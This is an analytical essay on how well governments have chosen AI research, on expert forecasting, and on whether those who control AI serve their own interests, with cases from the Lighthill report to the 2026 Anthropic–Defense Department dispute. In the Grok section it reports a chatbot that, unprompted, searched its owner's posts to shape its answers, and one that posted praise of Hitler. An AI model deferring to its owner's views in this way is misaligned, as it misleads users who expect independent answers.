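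## How well have governments and expert bodies chosen in the past?

Governments have been choosing which AI research to fund since before the personal computer existed, so their record can help test the claim that officials can recognise good technology. The test is only partial, because officials usually chose projects for their scientific promise or for national advantage and rarely asked how the projects would affect wages or friendships. Their choices show how well they could predict what would work, which is easier than predicting what would benefit people.

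### Britain cuts back

In 1972 the mathematician James Lighthill submitted a report on AI to the Science Research Council, the main funder of university science in Britain. He was an expert on fluid flow and said he had no previous acquaintance with AI. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that he worked on the review for 39 days and charged £491.40. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill described the report as a lay person's view of the field after two months of reading and talking to researchers.

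He sorted the research into three groups. One automated practical tasks and another used computers to study the brain. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) recounts that he credited both with real gains. He largely dismissed the third group, which lay between them and studied intelligence for its own sake, with much of the work involving robots. He also thought programs that proved theorems had disappointed because of a "combinatorial explosion". If a program has ten choices at each step of a proof, it faces 100,000 possible sequences after five steps and ten billion after ten, so a computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further in the same time.

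According to Russell and Norvig's textbook, the government based its decision to end support for AI research in most British universities on the Lighthill report. Specialists protested at the time. McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* pointed out that Lighthill named many researchers but no specific papers, and Donald Michie, who led much of the work at Edinburgh, thought him unqualified and hasty. However, they had budgets to protect, and Michie himself had mapped the field in a very similar way in 1964. Agar shows from the archives that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, and that throughout his career Lighthill had believed the best research was tied closely to practical problems. By choosing a reviewer with known views and hinting at what it expected, the council partly shaped the review's conclusions.

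The Lighthill report's assessment of results up to 1972 holds up fairly well, but the report guided funding for only about ten years. Roger Needham, a computer scientist who had broadly agreed with Lighthill, reviewed the field again with Peter Swinnerton-Dyer in 1982, and they recommended significantly upgrading staff and facilities at Edinburgh. Lighthill replied that his report had helped Edinburgh to flourish. In 1984 the government began paying to rebuild the field, largely because it feared competition from Japan. It did this through the Alvey Programme, six years of support for information technology, including AI systems that store specialists' knowledge. Nobody can say what steady funding would have produced in the meantime, though the computers of the 1970s were far too slow for the methods behind today's chatbots.

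### Japan chooses one path

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced its Fifth Generation Computer project in 1981 and started it the following year. The ministry wanted computers that could reason with large stores of knowledge, and it chose a method called logic programming. The programmer gives the computer facts and rules and asks a question, instead of writing out a procedure. For example, if the computer is told that Aiko is Ben's mother, Ben is Chie's father, and a parent's parent is a grandparent, it can prove that Aiko is Chie's grandmother. Real problems involve enormous numbers of possible chains of reasoning, so the project also built special machines with many processors to follow different chains at once.

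The Fifth Generation Computer Project received ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) between 1982 and 1992 and employed about 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). At the final stage, the institute in charge had 90 staff and its subcontractors had another 500 (Uchida, 1994, *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project*).

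The project achieved a good deal technically. Its largest machines had about 1,000 processors, and some programs sped up almost in proportion to the number used, which is hard to achieve because processors tend to wait for one another. Its theorem prover settled some open problems in a branch of algebra. Uchida worked at the institute and is not a neutral source, but he also reports that the ministry's own review committee rated the results highly as scholarship but judged them too far from the market's needs for computer companies to commercialise within a few years.

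One obstacle was that all the main software ran only on the project's own machines. While the engineers were building them, ordinary workstations became so much faster and cheaper that few customers had reason to buy a specialised one. The ministry then spent another ¥2.6 billion over two years adapting the software for standard computers and giving it away. By late 1994, just over 2,100 people had downloaded it.

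A June 1992 New York Times report, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, concluded that the ministry's choice had seemed wise in 1982 but that the industry had then moved in another direction. Japan's willingness to stick to a long plan, usually considered a strength, became a liability in this case. Warren, who worked in the field, made the same complaint in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*. He thought the project had greatly advanced research in logic programming, but that planning ten years of basic research in advance, with fixed phases and promised machines, makes it impossible to change direction when the evidence changes.

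Assessments of Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems (FGCS) project depend on when they are made. In June 1992 the German computer scientist Bibel wrote in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* that its economic impact so far was "probably close to zero" but might become enormous. The ministry was right that computers would need many processors working together, since modern AI runs on chips built that way. But it was wrong about the software, which was what made the project distinctive. Today's leading systems learn from examples, and hardly any of them work by proving statements from a programmer's rules, as the project's software did.

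The project also trained engineers, hundreds or perhaps thousands by the newspaper's estimate, and drew Japanese researchers into the international community. Its largest effect may have been on other governments. Garvey (2020), in *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race*, argues that the project set off a global race lasting more than a decade. American firms formed a research consortium, Britain started Alvey, and the US Defense Department began a programme larger than Japan's, all before it was clear whether the Japanese had chosen well.

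### Strategic Computing

DARPA, the US Defense Department's agency for advanced research, spent just over $1 billion on its Strategic Computing programme between 1983 and 1993. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) gives this total and is the fullest account of any of these projects. DARPA intended to advance a whole field at once. Its planners drew a pyramid with shared equipment and better chips at the bottom, then faster computers, then AI software, and at the top machines that could see, speak and reason. Progress at each level was supposed to support progress at the next.

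The two men who sold the plan disagreed about how it would work. Robert Kahn, who conceived it, wanted to support promising research and see what it made possible. His director, Robert Cooper, believed that Congress and the armed services would pay only for products with delivery dates. The published plan included both Kahn's pyramid and Cooper's timeline, along with promises of a self-driving vehicle, an automated assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help commanders manage battles. Kahn, Cooper and the manager hired to reconcile them all left within months of one another in 1985. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the programme, none of which lasted long.

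DARPA's planners misjudged which parts would succeed. They had the highest hopes for expert systems, which apply rules collected from specialists, and for computer vision, but these were the greatest disappointments. Speech recognition and programs that handle ordinary language met or exceeded their goals. The navy got two useful planning systems, but DARPA cancelled the vehicle and the pilot's assistant. Military planners also got logistics software that is said to have contributed enough to the 1991 Gulf War to justify all of DARPA's AI spending in the programme. Roland and Shiman repeat the claim without endorsing it, and it would be hard to check.

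DARPA's missed opportunity was networking. It was the agency best placed to foresee the internet, having paid for its forerunner, the ARPANET, and Kahn had made his name working on networks. But a colleague kept networking out of Strategic Computing until the late 1980s, by which time the National Science Foundation had taken the lead, and DARPA spent its extra billion elsewhere. In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, Bowen wonders what might have happened if the programme had backed networks instead of AI, since Tim Berners-Lee was developing the World Wide Web with almost no money. The comparison is a little unfair, because the web depended on networks that governments had already paid for.

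Strategic Computing also shows how support can tilt a market. By 1993 two suppliers that DARPA had favoured, Thinking Machines and Intel, held about two thirds of the commercial market for computers with very large numbers of processors. Congress's auditors found that DARPA had made no major purchases of new machines from the two companies' rivals, and that the software for such computers was still too primitive to make them useful. An able official had kept buying a design he believed in, and nothing in the account suggests bribery or even unusual lobbying. He lost his post in August 1993, and Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy a year later.

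DARPA learned less from this work than it could have. When machine intelligence proved out of reach, it dropped that goal and redirected the work towards faster computing for scientific problems. It had commissioned a history of the effort, but a later director withdrew the funding because he thought a favourable account would look like a whitewash and an unfavourable one would help the agency's enemies. His reasoning was shrewd, and it explains why such records are scarce. Roland and Shiman want Congress to require a post-mortem whenever it funds a project on this scale.

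### The driverless car, attempted twice

DARPA returned to driverless vehicles in 2004 with a different method. It offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle finished first, without a driver, on a desert route from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada. Fifteen finalists started, and DARPA's *Grand Challenge* records that none completed the course. The agency announced another race the next day. Eighteen months later, five of the 195 teams that had entered got a vehicle round a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's car won $2 million with a time of 6 hours 53 minutes, according to DARPA (2014). In the third contest, in 2007, vehicles had to merge, park and negotiate junctions in traffic. Six finished, led by one from Carnegie Mellon University, as DARPA recounts.

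The later contests gave DARPA a way to choose between methods that did not depend on an official's opinion. A finish line alone does not explain their success, because Strategic Computing also had dates and demonstrations, and its vehicle failed. In the 1980s DARPA's managers had to decide which laboratory's approach to vision to support, and a wrong decision held up everything built on it. In 2005 teams could try any approach they liked. DARPA needed to know only whether a car had finished, and it paid nothing to teams whose cars had not.

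The contrast favours prizes less than it first appears to. Sensors and computers had improved for twenty years by the time of the race, and the race really cost far more than $2 million because teams had to find their own backing. The earlier programme also contributed. Carnegie Mellon's self-driving research vehicles, which began under Strategic Computing, were still running after DARPA cancelled its own, and the university's long experience can only have helped it in 2007. A government that had offered the same prize in 1985 would probably have waited a long time for a winner.

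### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed to produce 300 million doses of safe and effective COVID-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. Sceptics scoffed because, according to BioCentury, no one had ever discovered, tested, manufactured and won approval for a vaccine against a new pathogen in under four years.

Officials planned to back several vaccines rather than guess which one would work. An article by the programme's leaders, quoted in gutsandgrowth's *Operation Warp Speed Strategy*, explains that they wanted two candidates based on each of four technologies. The variety of technologies mattered as much as the number of candidates. Suppose each candidate has a one in five chance of success. If their chances are independent, backing eight gives an 83% chance that at least one works. If vaccines that share a technology always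 succeed or fail together, the chance is 59% with two candidates from each of four technologies and 20% with all eight from one technology, the same as backing a single candidate.

The government also bought doses before it knew whether they would work. By the time the first large trials were under way, it had put more than $10 billion into candidate vaccines, and companies were preparing to make hundreds of millions of doses that might have to be thrown away, the Rainforest Journalism Fund reported. Regulators authorised two vaccines in December 2020, each about 95% effective in trials. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that companies had released 63.7 million doses by 31 January 2021 and had not met the production goal. The programme's scientific head had predicted a few hundred million by the end of 2020, which was about ten times too high.

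Officials made a bad forecast but still ran a successful programme, because the plan did not depend on accurate forecasts. That protection is expensive, since backing eight vaccine candidates at $1.25 billion each costs $10 billion. If a working vaccine is worth $100 billion, backing one candidate has an expected net gain of $18.75 billion, and backing eight has an expected net gain of about $73 billion. If a working vaccine is worth only $10 billion, backing one candidate still has an expected net gain of $0.75 billion, but backing eight has an expected net loss of about $1.7 billion. In 2020 the high value of a vaccine was beyond serious dispute, as the United States had recorded about 449,000 Covid-19 deaths by early February 2021.

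The vaccine programme also had a better target than the driving contests did. Preventing an illness is itself a benefit, and a trial measures it directly. Finishing a course shows that a car can drive, but gives little evidence of whether driverless cars will make roads safer or what will happen to people who drive for a living. For most AI systems, the tests a government can run are also better at measuring what the system can do than whether it benefits society.

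### How accurate are official forecasts of cost?

Governments also make choices when they regulate, and American agencies have to estimate a rule's cost in advance. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared the forecasts for 28 rules, mostly on pollution and workplace safety, with later studies of what happened. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three.

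Environmental and safety agencies seem to have overestimated the total cost of regulation mainly because they overestimated how much would change, not because officials exaggerated the burden. Their forecasts of the cost per unit, such as the price of fitting one factory with a filter, were often accurate, and the wrong ones were about as likely to be too low as too high. If an agency expects 1,000 factories to fit filters at $50,000 each, it forecasts a cost of $50 million. If 300 of them already have filters or ignore the rule, the cost is $35 million, and the agency has overestimated both the cost and the reduction in pollution.

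Rules that used economic incentives, such as taxes or tradable permits, were an exception. Agencies consistently overestimated the unit costs of these rules, apparently because firms found cheaper ways to comply than expected. This is modest evidence for pricing harms rather than prescribing technologies.

Later reviews do not change this picture much. In a 2005 review of 47 rules, the US Office of Management and Budget found that agencies had overestimated benefits far more often than they had underestimated them. The Environmental Protection Agency's own case studies, published in 2014, tended to find that costs had been overestimated, but they covered too few rules to establish a general bias. All these comparisons include only rules that someone studied afterwards, and researchers may be more likely to study rules that went wrong. The comparisons also concern known pollutants and existing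 equipment. It must be harder to forecast how an AI system that does not yet exist will affect habits that have not yet formed.

### Can experts predict what will help people?

Two large experiments asked experts to predict the results of programmes meant to change behaviour, and they seem to contradict each other.

In *Megastudies Improve the Impact of Applied Behavioural Science*, Milkman, Gromet and colleagues (2021) tested 54 four-week digital programmes meant to get 61,293 members of an American gym chain to exercise more. Thirty scientists designed the programmes in separate small teams. About 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly visits, by between 9% and 27%. The best one gave people a small reward for coming back after a missed workout. Only 8% of the programmes had a measurable effect after the four weeks.

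The researchers then described the programmes to outside judges, including public health academics and behavioural science practitioners, and asked them how well each would do. On average the judges overestimated the benefits about ninefold, and the correlation between predicted and actual effects was close to zero. The following year, a team led by Milkman tested 22 text messages encouraging flu vaccination on nearly 700,000 pharmacy customers. The most effective message told patients that a vaccine was waiting for them, and neither experts nor lay people had predicted that it would do best.

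DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, got a much more encouraging answer. They paid online workers to press two keys alternately for ten minutes and varied how they motivated them. Some workers earned a few cents for every hundred points, while others raised money for charity or were told how well other people had done. DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 academic experts to predict the average score under 15 of these treatments. The experts' average forecast was close to the real results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts.

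Part of the success comes from averaging. Suppose the true score is 2,000 and three experts guess 1,700, 2,100 and 2,350. Their average is 2,050, which is closer than any single guess because their errors partly cancel. Averaging can't remove an error that everybody shares. If the gym judges all believed that reminders and rewards work much better than they do, asking a thousand more of them would have given a more precise estimate with the same error.

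The experts predicting key-pressing scores were less likely to share such an error. DellaVigna and Pope first told them the results of three other treatments: people scored about 1,520 with no payment for performance, 2,030 at one cent per hundred points and 2,175 at ten cents. An expert who knew nothing else could guess that most of the remaining results lay between 1,520 and 2,175. The task was also simple and the same for everyone, whereas going to the gym depends on weather, children and whether someone has moved house.

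The gym judges' failure to predict which programmes would work best may have been partly bad luck. The 54 programmes shared 61,293 people, so each had only about 1,100. If many of the programmes were about equally good, chance would largely determine their ranking, and no judge could have predicted it. But chance doesn't explain why the judges overestimated the programmes' effects ninefold.

The two studies' findings are more alike than their headlines suggest. DellaVigna and Pope found that experts estimated scores more accurately than non-experts but ranked the treatments no better. Citations, academic rank and experience of similar experiments did not predict accuracy either. An official choosing between two AI tutors mainly needs to know which is better, so this evidence gives her no reason to expect a professor's ranking to be more accurate than a non-expert's.

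### What experts have said about AI

*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Achieving the Sustainable Development Goals* (2020), by Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues, is the best-known expert assessment of whether AI will benefit society, though it predates today's chatbots. It covers the 169 targets that the United Nations set for 2030, on matters from hunger to biodiversity. A group of specialists looked for published evidence that AI could help or hinder each target and agreed on a verdict. They concluded that AI could help achieve 134 targets and could inhibit 59, which means it could do both for at least 24.

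The first number, 134, is a count of possibilities, though people have often quoted it as a forecast. The method gives no weight to size, so a pilot project that finds leaking pipes and a technology that ends water shortages would each add one, and 134 small improvements could be worth less than one large harm. Vinuesa and colleagues warned that researchers and companies have an interest in publishing positive results, which would lengthen the list of benefits. The exercise was a reasonable summary of the literature in 2020, but it could hardly have covered AI companions or the automation of programming, which few people were then studying.

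AI experts are more optimistic about AI than the American public. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, the Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts, whom it found among authors and speakers at AI conferences. It found that 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. For AI's effect on how people do their jobs, 73% of the experts and 23% of the public expected a positive effect.

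The experts know far more about what AI can do, so their view should carry more weight on questions of capability. But speaking at an AI conference gives them no obvious advantage in judging whether cheaper software will improve receptionists' working lives. The experts also have careers that depend on AI, while many members of the public would be harmed if things went badly. The experts disagreed among themselves too, with 63% of the men expecting a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the women. Technical knowledge alone would not produce a gap that wide, so something else must be shaping the answers, perhaps experience of who tends to gain from new technology.

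The public and the experts were closer on regulation. Among the public, 62% had little or no confidence that the American government would regulate AI effectively, as did 53% of the experts, and majorities of both worried more that it would do too little than too much. People elsewhere have more confidence in their own governments. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025, a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, while 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. These surveys measure reputation, not the quality of decisions. Distrust can stop a government from acting on a good choice, but a trusted regulator may still choose badly. Japan's trade ministry, for example, was among the most admired in the world when it began the Fifth Generation computer project.

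### When the choices have been reliable

Officials have done best when they could find out quickly that they were wrong. The vaccine trials gave results within months and the desert race within a day, while the Fifth Generation's managers spent ten years on machines whose market was disappearing. Quick results help only if someone is free to act on them, and Warren objected to the Japanese plan on those grounds. DARPA changed course repeatedly, but mostly because new managers arrived with new ideas.

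Supporting several approaches and letting a test decide between them has also helped. This works when people agree on the test in advance and the losers can't rewrite it. The National Science Foundation's reviewers never had such a test for "broader impacts", and DARPA had none for Strategic Computing's goal of machine intelligence, which is partly why it could drop the goal without admitting defeat.

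Prizes and trials suit problems that are nearly solved. For research further from practical use, the best statistical evidence comes from Japan, where the government sponsored many research consortia, including the Fifth Generation. In *Japanese Research Consortia* (1997), Branstetter and Sakakibara found that frequent participants spent more on research and got more out of it, even after allowing for the likelihood that better firms joined more often. Their later paper, *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, measured each consortium's results by patents in its target technologies. Consortia did better when members had more to learn from one another, and they were most effective when they focused on basic research. There was weaker evidence that they did worse when members competed to sell the same products.

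By that standard, the Fifth Generation project had a suitable subject, but the ministry was wrong to run basic research as though it were developing a product. The finding supports governments funding general knowledge and letting companies decide how to use it more than it supports governments choosing the applications. Patents are also a poor measure of social benefit, since a firm can patent a more addictive social media feed as well as a better hearing aid.

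Some aims for AI fit these conditions well. A health ministry could ask for software that detects tuberculosis in chest X-rays, let any team enter, compare the results with laboratory tests and pay for whichever system missed the fewest cases at an acceptable rate of false alarms. It could do this without predicting where AI is going. A ministry that wanted AI companions that leave people less isolated could also run a trial, but a month might show nothing, as in the study by Kirk and colleagues, and the effects that mattered might take years to appear. By then the product would have changed many times. If the aim were AI that raises wages across the economy, officials would have no untreated economy to compare with and would have to rely on forecasts again.

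## Will those who control AI pursue their own interests?

The Chamberlens knew that forceps saved lives but kept the instrument secret, so knowing which technology is beneficial doesn't ensure that anyone will provide it. The economist Maximilian Kasy thinks that most harm from AI has a similar cause, in that the people who control it want something other than what would be good for everyone else.

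### Kasy's argument

Kasy (2025), in *The Means of Prediction*, builds his case in four steps:

1. An AI system makes some measurable quantity as large as possible, and a person has to choose that quantity.
2. The people who choose it are the ones who control what it takes to build AI: data, computing power, expertise and energy. Kasy calls these resources the "means of prediction".
3. The interests of those people differ from other people's. In a capitalist economy they are mostly owners who want profit, but they also include prison officials and secret police.
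4. A system can therefore harm people while working exactly as its makers intended.

Kasy's main example is a social media feed that promotes outrage because outrage brings engagement and advertising clicks. This is the second of Korinek and Balwit's two cases, in which the operator learns that the feed causes polarisation and carries on. Kasy goes further than they do by treating this case as the usual one.

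*The Political Economy of AI* (Kasy, 2024) describes the standard rule for decisions such as hiring, which is to accept everyone whose predicted value exceeds the cost. Suppose a job costs a firm $50,000 a year. The software predicts that one applicant will add $56,000 and that another, equally skilled but likely to need time off to care for a parent, will add $49,000. The firm hires only the first. Both predictions may be correct, and the decision would then pass several common fairness tests, because they check whether a decision-maker's errors fall unequally on different groups. A bank that could predict perfectly who would repay a loan would pass these tests even if it refused nearly everyone in a poor district.

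Kasy also suggests a way to measure power. Economists normally choose the weights in a social welfare function first and then judge the policy, but one can also start from the policy and work out which weights would justify it. For example, the change to a feed that earns a platform £1 million and does £3 million of damage to everyone else maximises social welfare only if a pound for the platform's owners counts more than three times as much as a pound for others. Kasy treats such implied weights as a sign of whose interests prevail. They can mislead, because a platform that didn't know about the damage would have the same implied weights as one that didn't care.

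The argument is weakest between the third step and the fourth. A baker's interests also differ from her customers', but she makes money only if they like the bread. Kasy needs to explain why the same pressure doesn't work on AI companies.

### Do AI systems have a single objective?

Kasy (2024) assumes that AI systems maximise "a single, measurable objective". Social media feeds come close to doing this. In 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement for each post, such as replying, reposting or lingering for two minutes. Engineers combine such predictions into a single weighted score, so whoever sets the weights chooses the objective.

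Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, fit less well, because nobody writes a formula for good answers at any stage of their training. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. They then have people, or other models, compare pairs of answers, and adjust the model towards the kind they prefer. Later training rewards results that a computer can check, such as a program that passes its tests. Some companies also write out principles. Anthropic, for instance, trains Claude on a long document that describes several values, which Claude is meant to weigh using judgement.

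Kasy could reply that each stage still has a numerical target, and that the company picks the judges, writes the principles and decides how much each stage counts. That supports the claim that someone is in charge of the process, but it doesn't show that the person in charge gets what she chose. Tao (2026) identifies this gap in *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk*, a review of Kasy's book. A large neural network can learn behaviour that diverges from its formal objective, for example by relying on a coincidence in its training data. Its developer could publish the objective, the data and every internal number without making the network's decisions understandable.

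The two arguments are compatible, because Kasy describes failures of social alignment and Tao describes failures of direct alignment. These need different remedies. Giving patients control of a hospital's AI system would help if the hospital had been using it to turn away expensive cases, but it would not fix a system that had learned to recognise the X-ray machine instead of the disease.

Tao finds a second gap in the book's emphasis on systems that predict, such as those that rank job applicants. Systems that write and talk can also affect what people believe before they take part in any decision about AI. If voters learn about a proposal to regulate a company from that company's chatbot, democratic control may have lost some of its value before they vote.

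### Can customers leave?

An economist who otherwise admired Kasy's book objected that cereal makers also choose their own objectives, yet few people think this calls for a theory of power, since anyone who dislikes one cereal can buy another. The economist found the best answer in the book's comparison between AI and the enclosure of common land. From the sixteenth century to the nineteenth, English landowners fenced off fields that villagers had shared. Farming became more productive and landowners richer, but many small farmers lost their living. On this comparison, AI companies have done something similar with the writing, pictures and conversations that people put online over several decades.

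The comparison with enclosure fits some people better than others. An illustrator can refuse to use an image generator, but she can't remove what it learned from her drawings or stop her clients from using it. Unlike the villagers, who lost the use of their field, she still has her drawings online, and her loss comes from a new competitor. Someone who only wants help with a spreadsheet has lost nothing to enclosure and can easily switch chatbots.

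Another of Kasy's arguments applies more widely. Machine learning finds patterns across people, so one person's data help to predict what another will do. Suppose a woman refuses to give an insurer her medical records. If a million others have shared theirs, the insurer may still be able to estimate her risk from her age, address and shopping, in which case her refusal makes hardly any difference.

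The people affected by an AI product are often not its customers. An employer buys the software that rejects a job applicant, and a government buys the software that assesses a benefit claim. The applicant's dissatisfaction reaches the vendor only if the employer shares it. Even users who choose a product for themselves may be trapped, like the students who would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok but wouldn't leave alone. Competition best restrains those who control AI when the person who uses a product also pays for it, bears its effects and can easily switch.

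### What happens when researchers change the feed

If Kasy is right, a feed built for engagement should differ from the one its users would choose. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this on 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They collected the first ten posts that the algorithm would have shown each person and the ten latest posts from accounts that person followed. Participants rated all the posts in random order. Because the second list reflected each user's choice of accounts, differences between the lists showed what the algorithm had added.

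Twitter's algorithm picked more emotional posts and more posts hostile to political opponents. The political posts it chose left readers feeling worse about the other side, and users did not prefer them. Earlier experiments at Twitter found that people spend longer on the algorithmic feed, so the algorithm increased their time on the platform without showing them more of the political posts they wanted. Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm's posts to make people happier, reasoning that a platform wants its users to come back. Readers did report more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

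The researchers also built a third list from the posts that each person said they wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, but perhaps more posts that agreed with the reader's views. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) similarly reports a controlled experiment in which combining personalised rankings with rewards for engagement made audiences more polarised and led them to more extreme material.

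These studies show that a profit-driven feed has costs. The largest test of what a better feed would cost the platform comes from Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They used a browser extension to alter what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, Reddit and X (formerly Twitter) for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. A control group of 2,729 kept the normal feeds, and the rest got one of five alternatives:

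- The first moved up posts that software rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned.
- The second did this and also moved down insults and moral outrage.
- The third replaced political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- The fourth replaced them with political posts likely to interest both parties.
- The fifth added news from 95 credible outlets of varied politics.

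Together, the alternative feeds narrowed the gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That reversed roughly two and a half years of widening, at about 0.6 points a year. Relative to the variation between people, however, the effect on polarisation was tiny, at 0.027 standard deviations. Users spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. They reported slightly fewer good experiences, and the researchers found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news.

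On this evidence, the conflict between profit and the public interest is smaller than Kasy's example suggests. A less divisive feed reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Reddit by a few seconds and increased it on X. Users also had a slightly worse experience, so Facebook could claim that leaving its feed alone serves them. The benefit to the public may also be small. Four earlier experiments run with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, tested changes such as showing posts in date order and found no effect on polarisation.

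The experiment could have underestimated both the effect of changing feeds and the cost to the platform. It reached people only on desktop computers, and Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed, because people who post for attention would adapt. The cost to the platform might also be much larger once advertisers adapted. Nearly half the people who installed the extension are missing from the final sample, usually because they removed it within a week or skipped the surveys, although the researchers found no sign that this differed between groups.

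### Grok and its owner

Those who control AI may have interests besides profit. Elon Musk founded xAI, and in 2025 the company's chatbot, Grok, several times reflected his opinions or the company's instructions.

In February, users discovered that Grok's hidden instructions told it to ignore sources claiming that Musk or President Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee, and the company removed the line. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that Musk had promoted, in answers about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had changed the instructions without permission. In July, after Musk complained that Grok repeated the established media, the company told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. Within days, Grok was posting praise of Hitler. Musk said it had been too compliant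 with users.

xAI released a new version that week. When the programmer Simon Willison asked it which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched X for Musk's posts before answering. Willison could find no instruction to do this. xAI later said the model had reasoned that, as xAI's product, it should find out what the company or Musk thought, and changed the instructions to stop it.

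The February instruction is the clearest case of an AI system protecting its owner, even if one employee wrote it. The praise of Hitler helped nobody, including Musk, and looks more like the unintended behaviour that Tao describes. The searches don't clearly fit either pattern, because the owner's views shaped the answers although nobody seems to have asked for that. If a model can infer who owns it and defer to that owner, the absence of a suspicious instruction is only weak evidence that its answers are independent.

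Outsiders noticed all four episodes within days because the behaviour was crude. A slight but consistent bias in how a chatbot described a tax proposal would be much harder to detect. Musk is also an unusually outspoken owner, so Grok shows what an owner can do but is weak evidence of how often others do it.

### Governments that decide what AI may say

Kasy counts states among the controllers of AI, and governments have interests of their own, such as staying in office. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that limits federal agencies to buying language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Few people would object to either aim, and the order's main example was a real fault in an image generator, which had changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and the American founders. But the order also singles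 out one ideology, "diversity, equity, and inclusion", as a destructive threat to reliable AI, and the president's own officials judge whether a product is neutral.

China regulates the AI that the public can use as well as the AI that the state buys. Its 2023 rules for generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. Under a technical standard published the next year, a developer has to sample at least 1,000 test questions and show that at least 90% of the answers are acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set that it should. The mandate and the objective match unusually well here, and part of what they protect is the Communist Party. The 2023 rules also forbid discrimination and require developers to respect privacy, so a regulator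 can serve the public and its own interests at the same time.

The American order is much milder, since a company can avoid it by not selling to the government, and courts can review it. But both governments describe their requirements as protecting the public, and neither lets anyone independent define what that means.

The same can happen with projects that look purely charitable. In 2018 the Argentine province of Salta announced a system, developed with Microsoft, to predict which girls would become pregnant as teenagers. Hernández Jurado and Maitra (2025) report in *The 'AI for Good' Agenda* that its promoters claimed 86% accuracy. That figure means little unless we know how common teenage pregnancy was among the girls assessed. If 14% became pregnant, a program that predicted "no" for every girl would be right 86% of the time. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires also found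 near-copies of the training records in the data used to test the system, which makes a model look more accurate than it is.

Salta announced the project while the country was debating whether to legalise abortion, and its backers included politicians who openly opposed legalisation. Preventing teenage pregnancy is a reasonable aim, and officials could sincerely hold it whatever their view on abortion. But a list of girls at risk drew attention to the girls and away from sex education and contraception, which some of the project's backers had reasons not to discuss. Hernández Jurado and Maitra see a similar pattern in India, where the government has linked Aadhaar, a biometric identity scheme meant to improve access to welfare, to camera surveillance of people sitting public service exams.

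Abeba Birhane, who runs an AI accountability laboratory in Dublin, thinks companies gain as well. In an interview, *AI for Good* (Birhane, 2026), she argues that the "AI for good" label lets them improve their image and deflect criticism of the rest of their business. She would drop the term and have governments demand evidence of the claimed benefits. In Salta, an independent test before launch would have exposed the inflated accuracy, but not the politics.

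### The Defense Department and Anthropic

In 2026, two controllers of the same AI system came into conflict. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to lift all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic lifted most of them but kept those two bans.

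Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that current AI is too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a person involved. He also argued that "lawful" is too weak a test for surveillance because the law was written before AI. The law already allows the government to buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can assemble them into a picture of someone's whole life.

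On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the Department would either label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company.

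Supporters of the government argue that Anthropic, an unelected supplier, shouldn't decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out under an elected president. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, adds that commanders can't base plans on a vital system if its vendor reserves control over how they use it. He writes for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, but that doesn't make his point any weaker.

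This argument supports choosing another supplier better than it supports the wider ban the government imposed. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin accepted that the Department could pick any vendor it liked, but ruled on 27 August that the wider ban was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The government had justified the ban with a four-page memorandum, most of which its lawyers no longer defended, and officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic despite portraying it as a saboteur. The record also showed that the two limits were only contractual, as Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the Department was using the model.

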